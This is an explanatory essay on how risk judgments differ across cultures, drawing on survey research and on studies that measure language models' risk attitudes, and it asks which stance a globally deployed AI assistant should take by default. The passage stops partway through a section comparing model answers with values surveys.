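# Whose risk judgments should a globally deployed AI assistant adopt when cultures disagree?

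## What is a risk judgment, and which parts of it can cultures disagree about?

An AI assistant is a chat product that a company builds on a large language model and offers to the public, usually in many countries. People ask assistants many questions about hazards, such as whether to vaccinate a child, whether genetically modified food is harmful, and how close to a power station they should live. Societies have answered many of these questions differently, sometimes in law, and a single assistant now advises people in nearly all of those societies.

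Suppose that people in Germany, France and Japan ask the same assistant whether it is safe to live near a nuclear power plant. Radiation affects the body in the same way everywhere, which is a good reason to give them all the same answer. But the plants and evacuation plans differ, and governments have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. The *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (IRGC, 2017), published by a centre in Lausanne that advises policy makers on risk, describes how many countries reacted to the 2011 Fukushima accident with moratoria or phase-outs, while others went on building reactors to meet their energy needs and cut air pollution and carbon dioxide.

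The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines "safe" as "without unacceptable risk". By that definition, judging whether something is safe requires asking how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. An engineer who can answer the first question has no special authority over the second.

### The four parts

In everyday speech, a risk is anything bad that may or may not happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings. The standard technical one is the probability of a harm multiplied by a measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. This meaning entered risk analysis through a 1975 American study of reactor safety, and analysts who compare nuclear energy with fossil fuels numerically usually have it in mind, according to *Philosophical Perspectives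 on Risk*. For comparing cultures, it is better to define risk as the probability and severity of a harm and keep the two numbers separate, because people who agree on the product may still care whether it comes from a likely minor harm or an unlikely severe one.

A judgment such as "it is safe to live there" contains at least four things on which people can differ.

- The risk estimate is a factual claim about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One neighbour expects a serious accident at the plant once in 100,000 years of operation, and another expects it once in 1,000.
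- Local conditions are facts about a place that change the estimate. A doctor in the Brazilian Amazon recommends the yellow fever vaccine and a doctor in Norway does not, because the virus circulates only in the first place.
- The risk evaluation is a judgment on whether the risk is acceptable, given its benefits, its distribution and who chose it. Two governments accept the same accident figures, and one builds reactors while the other closes them.
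- The risk attitude is how willing someone is to accept a chance of loss for a better average outcome. Two savers agree on the odds, and one buys shares while the other keeps cash.

Local conditions get a place of their own because people who differ over them may both be right. Risk analysts have a simple way to show this. One of the measures that Aven and colleagues give for risk is a product of three terms:

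expected harm = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

In an invented example, two nuclear plants each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious release. Near the first, the wind would carry the release over the town half the time, and a slow evacuation would leave 200 people dead. The expected harm is 0.00001 × 0.5 × 200, or one death in a thousand years. Near the second, the wind blows towards the town a tenth of the time, and a well-drilled evacuation would limit the deaths to 20, so the expected harm is one death in fifty thousand years. The risk to the first town is fifty times higher, even though the reactors are equally reliable. An assistant would be wrong to use the second town's figures to tell a resident of the first to calm down.

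The risk evaluation can differ even when people agree on every number. Anna and Ben are each thinking of renting a flat near a reactor. Both accept that living there would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year, and both would accept that risk only to save at least €50 a year. The flat would save Anna €2,000 a year compared with anything else within reach of her job, but it would save Ben only €20, because he works from home and has other offers. So Anna should move in and Ben should not, though neither is mistaken about radiation. If both asked an assistant whether the flat was "safe enough", a single yes or no would mislead one of them. A government would see the same risk differently again, because if 100,000 people around the plant each face it, an average of one will die every year, and those who die may never have agreed to the plant.

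Consent of this kind matters to many people independently of the size of the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates societal risks, such as those from a liquefied gas terminal, which people tend not to choose, from individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet. The distribution of risk matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The first option has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.9 against 1, so a rule that counts only expected deaths requires it. Many people would refuse because it is unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. A village next to a reactor that powers a distant city can make a milder version of the same complaint.

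IRGC's risk evaluation grades a risk as acceptable if nobody needs to reduce it, tolerable if its benefits justify taking it with precautions, and intolerable if no precaution would be enough. Under European law, countries can share an assessment of a genetically modified crop but evaluate its risk separately. Since 2015, a member state has been able to restrict or ban cultivation of a crop on its own territory even if the crop has passed the EU's safety assessment.

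Risk attitude is different from pessimism. A pessimist's risk estimate gives bad outcomes too high a probability, while a risk-averse person may have the probabilities exactly right and still avoid the option with the worst possible outcome. The usual test for risk aversion is a gamble. Someone who would be equally happy with €30 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of €100 is risk-averse about money, because the gamble is worth €50 on average. Similar choices arise over lives. Suppose one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and another carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, so a person who prefers the first accepts twice as many deaths on average in order to rule out the large disaster. People have long disputed whether that preference is reasonable, but it is not an arithmetic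 error. It bears directly on nuclear power, where, according to IRGC, most experts see a low probability of a potentially devastating event.

A single decision rarely reveals which part of the judgment produced it. If Ben turned down the flat even with Anna's €2,000 saving, he might distrust the estimate, resent the plant's owners or dislike gambling with his life at any price. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of this problem by asking each language model for two answers. The model first reported how dangerous a situation looked, for instance a drone flight in uncertain wind, and then chose how boldly to act. The paper treated the link between the two answers as the model's risk attitude. This measure removes differences in belief, but it still includes some of the risk evaluation, because the link also depends on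 how much a model cares about a lost drone or a dead patient.

These parts overlap, since even deciding how much evidence to require before calling something dangerous involves a view about which mistake would be worse. Separating them still helps clarify an old dispute about expert and lay judgments of risk. Expert judgment, as risk researchers commonly use the term, focuses on probabilities and measurable harm. Lay judgment is an overall response to a hazard, including whether people chose the exposure, whether they can control it, how well anyone understands it and how much they dread it. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (Balog-Way, McComas and Besley, 2020) recounts that in the early 1980s many researchers treated expert judgment as objective and lay judgment as irrational, and saw their task as bringing the public's views into line with the experts'. Critics called this the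 deficit model. Most of the field has since abandoned it, though it still has supporters in industry and government.

*Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science* (Covitt and Anderson, 2022) quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic's view that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards, but that their basic conception of risk is "much richer than that of the experts". This is a strong argument for giving the public a say in the risk evaluation, but it gives no reason to prefer the public's estimate of the probability of a nuclear meltdown. The paper also describes ways in which lay reasoning goes wrong, such as taking a scientist's admission of uncertainty as a sign that the work is worthless.

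### How an assistant comes to have a risk stance

An answer about a hazard conveys a risk stance, an overall position that combines an estimate, an evaluation and an attitude. "The danger is tiny and you have no reason to worry" contains all three. An assistant's default stance is the one it takes when it knows nothing about the user or the place. This default has four main sources and can arise without a developer choosing it.

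A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and so picks up how people write about danger in safety leaflets, accident reports, forum arguments and insurance contracts. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. If raters reward a warning at the end of every reply, the assistant will learn to add warnings. Sun and colleagues found a stable risk attitude in most of the six models they tested, and they suspect that it comes from these two stages. This remains a hypothesis, because they tested finished models and could not show at which stage the attitude arose.

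Developers also write rules, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its own in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind them. Some rules are fixed limits that no user can lift, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb. Others are defaults, some easier to override than others. Tone can adapt to the context without anyone asking, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. By that standard, an assistant may speak more gently to a frightened user, but it should not quote a lower accident rate because the user writes in French. The rules are a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it. The rules also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which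 matters for a question like "Why do people near reactors keep getting ill?"

Finally, companies and users can add instructions at the time of use. An insurer that builds a product on a model might ask it for plenty of warnings, and its customers would then get more cautious answers than people who use the same model directly. Users can store standing instructions, and some products remember earlier conversations. Even a small detail may change an answer. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports experiments in which three leading models changed their advice on personal dilemmas according to the country the user named. Those dilemmas concerned matters such as marriage and authority at work, so the experiments don't show whether advice about risk changes in the same way.

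### Three policies

A developer who wants to choose a risk stance deliberately has three broad policies available.

Following local norms means giving the advice that the user's society or its authorities would give. It applies to the risk evaluation and the risk attitude. Supporters can argue that a country that has debated nuclear power for decades has decided what it will tolerate, and that a foreign company has no standing to reopen the question with individual residents.

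Following expert consensus means giving the conclusion that most qualified researchers share, wherever the user lives. It applies primarily to the risk estimate, and the argument for it is that a reactor's accident rate does not depend on the user's nationality. How far it should extend beyond estimates is debatable, because expert bodies also recommend actions, and a recommendation already includes an evaluation of the risk.

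Neutrality means taking no side, which an assistant can do by declining to answer, presenting both sides, or giving facts without a verdict. The aim is to leave the risk evaluation and the risk attitude to the user, who will live with the consequences. The three methods treat the risk estimate differently, though. An assistant that gives only facts must still decide what the facts are, and presenting both sides can make a settled estimate look open.

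Asked about the power plant, an assistant that follows local norms would tell a user in a country closing its reactors that society there has judged the risk not worth running. It would tell a user in a country building reactors that the authorities consider the plants safe. An assistant that follows expert consensus would give both users the same figures for the same kind of plant, and the same conclusion if the experts have one. A neutral assistant might give both users the figures without calling the plant safe or unsafe. An assistant could also combine these approaches, for example by using expert consensus for the estimate and local norms for the evaluation.

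All three depend on getting local conditions right, but none addresses those conditions by itself. OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation. A person who asks about living near "the plant", without saying which plant or how far away the house is, has not yet given the assistant enough information for a good answer under any policy.

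## How much do countries differ in what they fear, and why?

Most international surveys ask people how much they worry about a hazard, and the answers combine all four parts of a risk judgment. Someone in Athens who worries about wildfires may think a fire is likely, live beside dry forest, find the risk unacceptable because nobody clears the undergrowth, or hate taking risks of any kind. So the surveys are better evidence of how much countries differ than of why they differ.

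### What the surveys found

The largest of them is the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts every two years for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2025 Gallup interviewed 143,459 people aged 15 and over in 140 countries and territories, and asked how worried they were that each of ten everyday hazards could cause them serious harm. According to the foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026), 77 per cent of the world's adults worried at least somewhat about road accidents, 71 per cent about long spells of extreme weather such as droughts and heatwaves, 60 per cent about food, and 52 per cent about the air they breathe.

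Individual countries lie far from these averages. Wildfires worried 94 per cent of people in Greece and 46 per cent in the United States. Only 29 per cent of Icelanders worried about drought and heat. Gallup's *About Half of World's Population Worried by Air Pollution* reports that 85 per cent of Swedes had no worries about their air, while 97 per cent of people in Mongolia's cities were worried about theirs.

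Gallup also asked people to name, in their own words, the greatest risk to their safety. *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety* reports that 34 per cent of Americans named road accidents, compared with 14 per cent of people worldwide, and 10 per cent named politics, compared with 1 per cent worldwide. The security association ASIS International reported that in the poll's 2021 edition, more than 40 per cent of people in Latin America and southern Africa named violent crime, while northern Europeans most often named road crashes.

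Differences within Europe tend to be smaller. Hohl and Gaskell (2008), in *European Public Perceptions of Food Risk*, analysed a 2005 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. About 1,000 people in each of 25 member states rated their worry about 14 food risks, from pesticides to putting on weight, on a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 4 (very worried). Sweden and the Netherlands had the lowest average, 2.3, and Italy, Greece and Cyprus the highest, 3.0. Fifteen countries fell between 2.6 and 2.8.

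*Cross-Cultural Risk Perception* (Renn and Rohrmann, 2000) collects four studies that each compared a few countries in more depth, together covering ten countries including the United States, France, Germany, Japan and China. Renn and Rohrmann concluded that no single theory could explain the results. People in different countries respond to similar features of a hazard, but how much each feature matters to them depends on social and cultural factors.

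Artificial intelligence is a newer hazard, and national attitudes toward it have had less time to settle. For *AI Perceptions Across Cultures*, Brauner and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to judge 71 statements about what AI might do in future. The German participants were more cautious overall and the Chinese more optimistic, but the Germans gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Perceived benefit had about twice as much influence as perceived risk on how positively they judged a development, while the two had about equal influence among the Chinese. The samples are too small to measure either nation's attitudes, but the results are a reason to look further.

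### Danger and experience

These differences exist partly because some places are more dangerous than others. In the World Risk Poll, people generally worry more about the ten hazards in countries where more people report recent harm from them. But Somalia, India, China, Comoros, the Philippines and Chad have the highest levels of reported harm in the world and comparatively little worry.

For wildfires, the poll's analysts compared the answers with satellite-era records of burned land. Across the 46 countries where fire had burned at least 2 per cent of the land in 2025, they found a correlation of 0.37 between reported harm and worry, which means that one accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the other. Eight of the ten countries with the most burned land are in sub-Saharan Africa, but people in Greece, Portugal and Mongolia worried most. This difference may be reasonable,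 since a fire on an empty savannah endangers fewer people than one on the edge of Athens.

Differences in worry about air pollution are harder to justify this way. Among countries with at least seven times the fine-particle level that the World Health Organization recommends, a median of 44 per cent of people worried about their air, compared with 51 per cent in countries at two to three times that level. Gallup suggests that people may not notice harm that builds up over decades, or may feel resigned to air they cannot change. People who are resigned may still estimate the risk accurately, unlike those who haven't noticed the harm.

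Low worry about heat can also be reasonable. Oman has an average temperature of 28°C, but only 33 per cent of its people were worried about droughts and heatwaves, less than half the world figure. Lloyd's Register Foundation points out that much of the Gulf has air conditioning and desalinated drinking water, so a hot, dry year does less damage there than in a country that depends on rain-fed farming. Omanis may therefore be judging their local conditions correctly. But the Foundation also mentions the possibility that people in oil-producing states take climate change less seriously.

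Experience has a similarly mixed effect on individuals. Among people with no recent experience of wildfire harm, 23 per cent were very worried about wildfires, compared with 42 per cent of those who knew a victim and 60 per cent of those who had suffered harm themselves. But among people who had both suffered harm and known other victims, only 42 per cent were very worried. Lloyd's Register Foundation interprets this as a sign that a hazard comes to seem normal where everyone lives with it. That is plausible, but the poll compares different people at one moment. Showing that worry fades with repeated exposure would require questioning the same people before and after several fires.

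The danger people in a country name most often can also be a misleading guide to how large that danger is. In an earlier edition of the poll, 46 per cent of Finns named road accidents as their greatest risk, the highest share anywhere, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Road crashes and crime and violence named as top perceived risks globally*. But Finland's rate of road deaths is low by world standards. People who have little reason to fear crime or hunger still have to name something, so they name traffic.

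### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s psychologists tried to find out why people fear some hazards more than the death statistics would justify. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked a group of people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. The participants judged the overall risk of each hazard and rated it on nine seven-point scales covering features typical of lay judgment, such as choice, control and dread.

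This approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. The ratings overlap heavily, because a hazard that people find uncontrollable usually also seems catastrophic to them. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions recur across studies: dread, which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and unfamiliarity, which combines newness, invisibility and poor scientific understanding. Some studies add the number of people exposed as a third dimension. Nuclear power scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while bicycles score low on both.

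Hohl and Gaskell note that researchers have found the same dimensions in the United States, Japan, Norway, France and Poland, though they add that the results may be similar because the questionnaires were. Their own data on food fit the pattern. Europeans worried least about poor hygiene in their own kitchens, with an average of 1.9, although it is the leading cause of food-borne illness in Europe. They worried most about pesticides, residues in meat and new viruses, at 2.9, because people feel in control of their own kitchens but cannot inspect the farms that produce their food.

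However, the paradigm explains differences between hazards better than differences between people. When researchers average everyone's ratings of each hazard, dread and unfamiliarity predict most of the variation in perceived risk between hazards. But averaging removes the disagreements among raters, which a comparison of cultures has to explain. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the same dimensions account for only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' judgments. Dread alone also can't explain why a Greek worries more than a Swede about the same pesticide, because something must first have made pesticides more dreadful in Greece.

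### Worldviews

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that no society can worry about everything, so each selects some dangers for attention, and the selection helps to defend a way of life. Their account, which became known as cultural theory, distinguishes four outlooks. Egalitarians distrust large institutions and see pollution and nuclear power as proof that those institutions are reckless. Individualists value free exchange and worry more about regulation that might stifle it. Hierarchists trust qualified authorities to manage technology and fear disorder. Fatalists expect little from any attempt to control events.

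The theory is strongest at explaining why people's opinions about seemingly unrelated hazards tend to go together, which accident statistics cannot explain. Someone who fears nuclear waste often also fears pesticides, even though you learn almost nothing about one by studying the other.

Researchers test the theory by asking people how far they agree with statements typical of each outlook and seeing how well the scores predict perceived risk. Sjöberg's *Explaining Risk Perception* (1997) found that the scores typically explained only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation between individuals, a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Defenders can reply that a short questionnaire measures a worldview badly, and that a weak correlation across the whole population is compatible with large differences between the people most committed to each outlook. Both points are fair, but they still leave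 most of the variation to other causes.

The theory is also hard to apply to countries. Douglas and Wildavsky's four outlooks exist side by side in every society, so they predict disagreement within Germany at least as readily as differences between Germany and France. They would predict national differences only if the mix of outlooks varied from country to country. *Cultural theory and risk perception*, a study of the United States and 20 European countries, offers some support for this. A country's average worldview was associated with the risks and benefits its people perceived, and it also changed how strongly their personal values affected those perceptions.

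Other researchers measure culture differently. *Influence of Culture on Risk Experience and Perceptions* (2022), from IPUR, a risk institute in Singapore, compares 86 countries on dimensions that include individualism and "masculinity", the usual label for a cultural emphasis on competition and achievement. Both were related to how people perceived present risks, but masculinity was the only cultural variable that significantly predicted worry about future ones. Such results are hard to interpret because countries that differ in competitiveness also differ in wealth, religion, history and much else.

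The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues turned cultural theory into a more testable psychological account called cultural cognition. They measure people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. They claim that people tend to accept whichever factual beliefs keep them in good standing with others who share their values. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed about 1,500 American adults the profile of a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and a stated view on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed guns. Participants were much more likely to consider the scientist a genuine expert when that view was the one their own cultural group tends to hold.

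This matters for the distinction between estimate and evaluation because values can change what people take the facts to be. But cultural cognition is limited as an explanation of national differences. Most of the evidence is American, and the mechanism applies only to hazards on which rival groups have already taken sides. For instance, where nobody treats vaccination as a sign of group loyalty, parents have no group position on it to defend.

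### Trust

Most people can't check a reactor's safety or a vaccine's side effects themselves, so they have to rely on someone else's word. In a study collected by Renn and Rohrmann, Slovic and colleagues compared France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, with the United States. French respondents saw the dangers of nuclear power as at least as great as Americans did, but had more confidence in the experts and officials who managed it. In this case, trust seems to have had less effect on how large people thought the risks were than on which risks they would accept.

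When Hohl and Gaskell controlled for people's trust in European food regulators, exposure to food stories in the media and whether they had children at home, the main patterns in worry about food barely changed. This suggests that trust in regulators explains little of those patterns. Yet trust was prominent when people described food risks in their own words, and Greeks talked about profit, markets, the state and inadequate controls far more than others did. A single question about confidence in a regulator may not capture this kind of suspicion.

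The idea is also hard to test worldwide, for the more basic reason that some of the places where it would be most interesting to test have no data. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists several countries, including Saudi Arabia, Oman, Morocco and Niger, where Gallup could not ask whether the government cares about people's wellbeing.

### Family as insurance

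The accounts so far concern how people think about danger. In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, Weber and Hsee (1998) tested whether culture also changes how much danger people are really in. They showed 86 American, 85 Chinese, 81 Polish and 31 German students 12 investments, each with its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The students stated the most they would pay for each investment and rated its riskiness from 0 to 100.

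The investments were worth $682 on average. The Chinese offered $487, the Poles $352 and the Americans $320, with the Germans close to the Americans. An economist who saw only these prices would conclude that the Chinese had a bolder risk attitude. But the Chinese also saw less risk in the same investments, rating them 42 on average where Americans rated them 52. Weber and Hsee separated the two possibilities with a simple model:

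price offered = expected return − b × perceived risk

The number *b* is how much a person marks down the price for each unit of risk they perceive, so it measures their attitude to risk separately from their perception of it. In all four countries most students marked prices down as perceived risk rose, from 67 per cent of the Chinese to 76 per cent of the Americans, and these proportions did not differ significantly. On average, the model explained 38 per cent of the variation in a student's prices when it used that student's own risk ratings, and 28 per cent when it used a standard statistical measure of risk instead.

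Their explanation is the cushion hypothesis. In a society with strong family obligations, relatives will help someone who loses a great deal of money, so the same gamble is less dangerous. On this view, the Chinese students accurately judged that they had more protection against large losses than the Americans did, rather than being braver. In the terms of the previous section, most of the apparent difference in risk attitude would be a difference in local conditions.

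The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive but not strong. The four countries' risk ratings fell in the order that individualism predicts, but four ratings would do so by chance one time in 24. The average value of *b* for the Chinese was less than half that for the Americans, a gap just short of statistical significance, so some difference in attitude may exist after all. Two later findings support the hypothesis. In separate experiments, the same researchers found that Chinese students took more risk than Americans with investments but not in medical or academic decisions, where a relative's money helps less. And Weber told the Chazen Web Journal of International Business that the measured size of people's social networks fully accounted for the difference between the two countries.

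### Translation and response style

Before explaining a difference between two countries, researchers have to be sure that the survey itself didn't cause it. The usual precaution against faulty wording is back-translation. One translator puts the questionnaire into, say, Polish, another puts the Polish back into English, and the team revises whatever has changed. Weber and Hsee did this, as did the Eurobarometer team. The World Risk Poll uses more than 130 languages. Gallup has an independent reviewer check each translation, and it tested the proposed new questions on 90 people in eight countries.

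Even a faithfully translated survey question can bring different things to mind in different countries. Before the Eurobarometer interviewers read out a list of food risks, they asked people what problems they associated with food. Hohl and Gaskell analysed the replies from seven countries and found larger national differences than the ratings had shown. Germans mentioned salmonella alongside mad cow disease and bird flu, while the British mentioned it in connection with careless cooking outside the home. A German and a Briton who both say they are "very worried" about salmonella may therefore want different things done about it. Hohl and Gaskell acknowledge that the software they used looks for contrasts in vocabulary and so tends to exaggerate them.

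Response style is a separate problem. People in some countries readily choose the ends of a scale, while people elsewhere prefer the middle or tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes. In the World Risk Poll, 88 per cent of Malawians and 87 per cent of South Koreans worried about wildfires, but 77 per cent of Malawians said they were *very* worried, compared with 52 per cent of South Koreans. The gap might reflect a difference in fear, or just in how freely people use the word "very".

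The same doubt applies to one of Hohl and Gaskell's main results. They found that national differences in food worry shrank by about half once they controlled for how likely people in each country considered other misfortunes, such as crime, car accidents and serious illness. They call this generalised risk sensitivity. But if Greeks simply choose higher numbers on four-point scales, they would score higher on both sets of questions, which would produce much the same pattern. Weber and Hsee could partly check for this because their national differences were larger for some investments than for others, which a uniform habit of choosing high or low numbers would not produce.

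Finally, surveys reach different kinds of people in different places. The median response rate for the 2025 poll was 73 per cent in southern Africa, where interviewers visit homes, and 3 per cent in northern and western Europe, where they telephone. In China, Gallup used an online panel of volunteers, so the usual margins of error don't apply. This matters because China is one of the six countries with high harm and low worry, and its large population influences every global average. Gallup also did not record politics as an answer in Saudi Arabia when it asked people about their greatest risk.

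### Does a country have a risk judgment at all?

Hohl and Gaskell's data allow a direct comparison of variation between countries with variation inside them. Country averages had a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 0.19 points on the four-point worry scale. Individuals within a country had a standard deviation of 0.60. The share of the total variation that lies between countries is then

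0.19² ÷ (0.19² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. The remaining 91 per cent lies between people who live in the same country. The average difference between women and men, 0.20 points, was about as large as the typical difference between one country and the European average.

People's answers overlap even between the countries at the extremes. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Swede would worry more about food than a randomly chosen Greek about one time in five. With a German and a French person, each would be about equally likely to worry more.

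Countries probably account for more than 9 per cent of the real variation, because some of the variation between individuals is noise, such as a bad mood or a misheard question. EU members are also more alike than countries worldwide, and general worry about food is a milder topic than one on which a country has fought elections, so a worldwide study of a single contested hazard might well find a larger national share. That share would have to be several times larger before nationality became a good guide to what a particular person thinks.

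Local figures are often a better guide than national ones to what people fear. In the World Risk Poll, 83 per cent of people in the western United States worried about wildfires, compared with 25 per cent in the Midwest, so the national figure of 46 per cent describes neither region well. In Mongolia, 97 per cent of city dwellers but only 49 per cent of rural people worried about their air. Much of the variation is geographical, because the American West has more fires and coal smoke collects over Ulaanbaatar.

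People who give the same answer in a survey sometimes fear different things. Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to name politics as their greatest risk, but many Democrats meant the current administration and many Republicans meant the Democratic Party. Although the two groups largely fear each other, their combined answers look like a single national fear.

A country can still have a single risk judgment in the sense that its parliament or regulator makes a decision for everyone. A law that closes reactors applies even to the people who voted against it. But such a decision doesn't establish that most residents share the reasoning behind it, and residents themselves may not know whether most do. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high*, three quarters of the world's adults consider climate change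 a serious threat to people in their country, but people underestimate how concerned their fellow citizens are.

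## Whose attitude to risk do assistants show by default?

When a user asks about a hazard without saying who or where they are, an assistant's answer still has to reflect some attitude to risk. Researchers have studied this default attitude with three kinds of test, which measure different things.

In the simplest tests, a model chooses between gambles with stated odds and prizes. Because it has nothing to estimate, its choice depends mainly on its attitude to risk. Other tests ask how dangerous activities such as skydiving are, or how likely the model would be to take part in them. Those answers combine the model's estimate of the risk, its evaluation of the possible outcomes and its attitude to risk. A third kind of test compares a model's answers to questions from an international values survey with those of people in each country. Most of these questions concern morality, religion, family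 or politics, so the comparison shows whose values the model's answers resemble but very little about risk.

The same model could turn down a good bet, rate skydiving as low-risk and answer questions about divorce much as Canadians do. A headline that calls assistants "cautious" or "Western" may be based on only one of these results.

### Choices between gambles

Economists describe risk attitude with a utility function, u(x), which measures how much an amount x is worth to someone. For a risk-averse person each extra euro is worth a little less than the one before, so the chance of winning 200 doesn't make up for an equal chance of losing 200. A common version is constant relative risk aversion:

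u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

*r* measures how risk-averse the person is. At *r* = 1 the formula divides by zero, so economists use the logarithm of x instead. To value a gamble, you average the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and then find the sure amount whose utility equals that average.

At *r* = 0, utility equals the amount, so an even chance of 100 or 400 is worth the same as a sure 250, its average. At *r* = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of the amount. The two outcomes then have utilities of 20 and 40, which average 30, the utility of a sure 225. At *r* = 1, utility is the logarithm of the amount, and the gamble is worth a sure 200. Someone with *r* = 1 would therefore give up 50, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. The attitude is "relative" because it depends on proportions. If both prizes were ten times larger, all three sure amounts would be too.

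*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) used choices of this kind to compare six small open models at different stages of training. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had also gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests. Each model repeatedly chose between two randomly generated lotteries. The researchers then fitted many utility functions, including constant relative risk aversion, to some of the choices and checked how often the best one predicted other choices.

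The best function predicted 94 per cent of choices for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and 70 per cent for the base version. For Qwen 2.5 the figures were 83 and 75 per cent. The lowest share was 60 per cent, not much better than chance, for a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Constant relative risk aversion fitted both Qwen 2.5 versions best, but the best function differed for the other models, and many of the best-fitting curves lacked the diminishing value of money that economists usually assume. A single value of *r* would therefore misdescribe several of these models, and Wang and colleagues warn that many earlier studies interpreted such values without checking the fit.

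They also gave the models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure a client's risk tolerance. With neutral instructions, all six models scored between 23 and 28, which counts as average. Cautious instructions lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score to 15 and aggressive ones raised it to 42, while the base version's score moved only between 21 and 31. Instruction tuning seems to have made the default easier to override. Further training on examples of the desired choices changed a model's attitude more reliably than instructions did, so a developer could probably produce the risk attitude they wanted.

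In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested much more capable models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked first for perceived danger and then for a decision, a method that also works on people. The models and 100 people flew a drone through uncertain wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment and divided money between investments. Each model did every task 100 times. The researchers scored every participant's decisions from 1 (very cautious) to 5 (very aggressive), averaged over all levels of perceived danger. People ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, but the models clustered in a narrow band near the human average.

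Sun and colleagues suspect that developers cause this clustering when they train a model on the combined preferences of many raters. Whatever the cause, very cautious and very bold people would both get help from a system whose attitude to risk is closer to a moderate person's than to their own. The study doesn't show which country's people the models resemble, because it grouped its human participants as cautious, neutral or aggressive rather than by nationality.

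The study also found that a model's attitude to risk carries over from one task to another, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money, so testing it only on drones would have given the wrong idea of how cautious it is with patients. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated at only 0.33 with each of the other two, which could easily be chance with only six models.

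### Ratings of risky activities

People can be bold in one part of life and timid in another. Elke Weber and colleagues designed a questionnaire to measure this. It asks how likely you would be to do risky things, such as bungee jumping or cheating on your taxes, and one version also asks how risky each seems.

In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 50 such items to twelve models. They converted the answers to a scale on which 20 means "extremely unlikely" to every item in an area and 100 means "extremely likely" to every item. All twelve models scored between 20 and 28 on ethical risks such as shoplifting, and between 52 and 74 on social risks such as moving to a new city. On health and safety, scores ranged from 20, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 52, for a small version of Llama. On recreational risks such as dangerous sports, they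 ranged from 52 to 82.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with human results from earlier studies. The models' ratings of how risky activities are showed great concern about every kind of risk, even extreme sports, and far more concern than people's ratings about health and moral risks. But their answers about how likely they would be to take such risks themselves often showed less concern than people's. The models were of the GPT-4 generation or older, so the size of the difference may have changed.

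A language model cannot smoke, so when asked how likely it is to smoke a pack of cigarettes a day, it has to answer from some idea of what a person, or a responsible assistant, ought to say. A score of 1 for smoking might reflect accurate medical knowledge, disapproval, or training against encouraging harm. Zhou and colleagues add that models may have learned the expected answers from similar questionnaires in their training text. Even so, these ratings are probably closer to everyday advice than lottery choices are, since a model that gives smoking a low rating for itself is unlikely to recommend it to a user. The overall pattern is also what you would expect if developers worked hardest to prevent answers that could injure someone or help them break the law.

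### Whose values do the answers resemble?

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that researchers kept calling language models "human-like" without saying which humans they meant. The team treated GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, as one more country in the World Values Survey, which had questioned 94,278 people in 65 nations. They had GPT answer each question 1,000 times, calculated how closely its answers followed each nation's average answers, and compared this with a measure of the nation's cultural distance from the United States.

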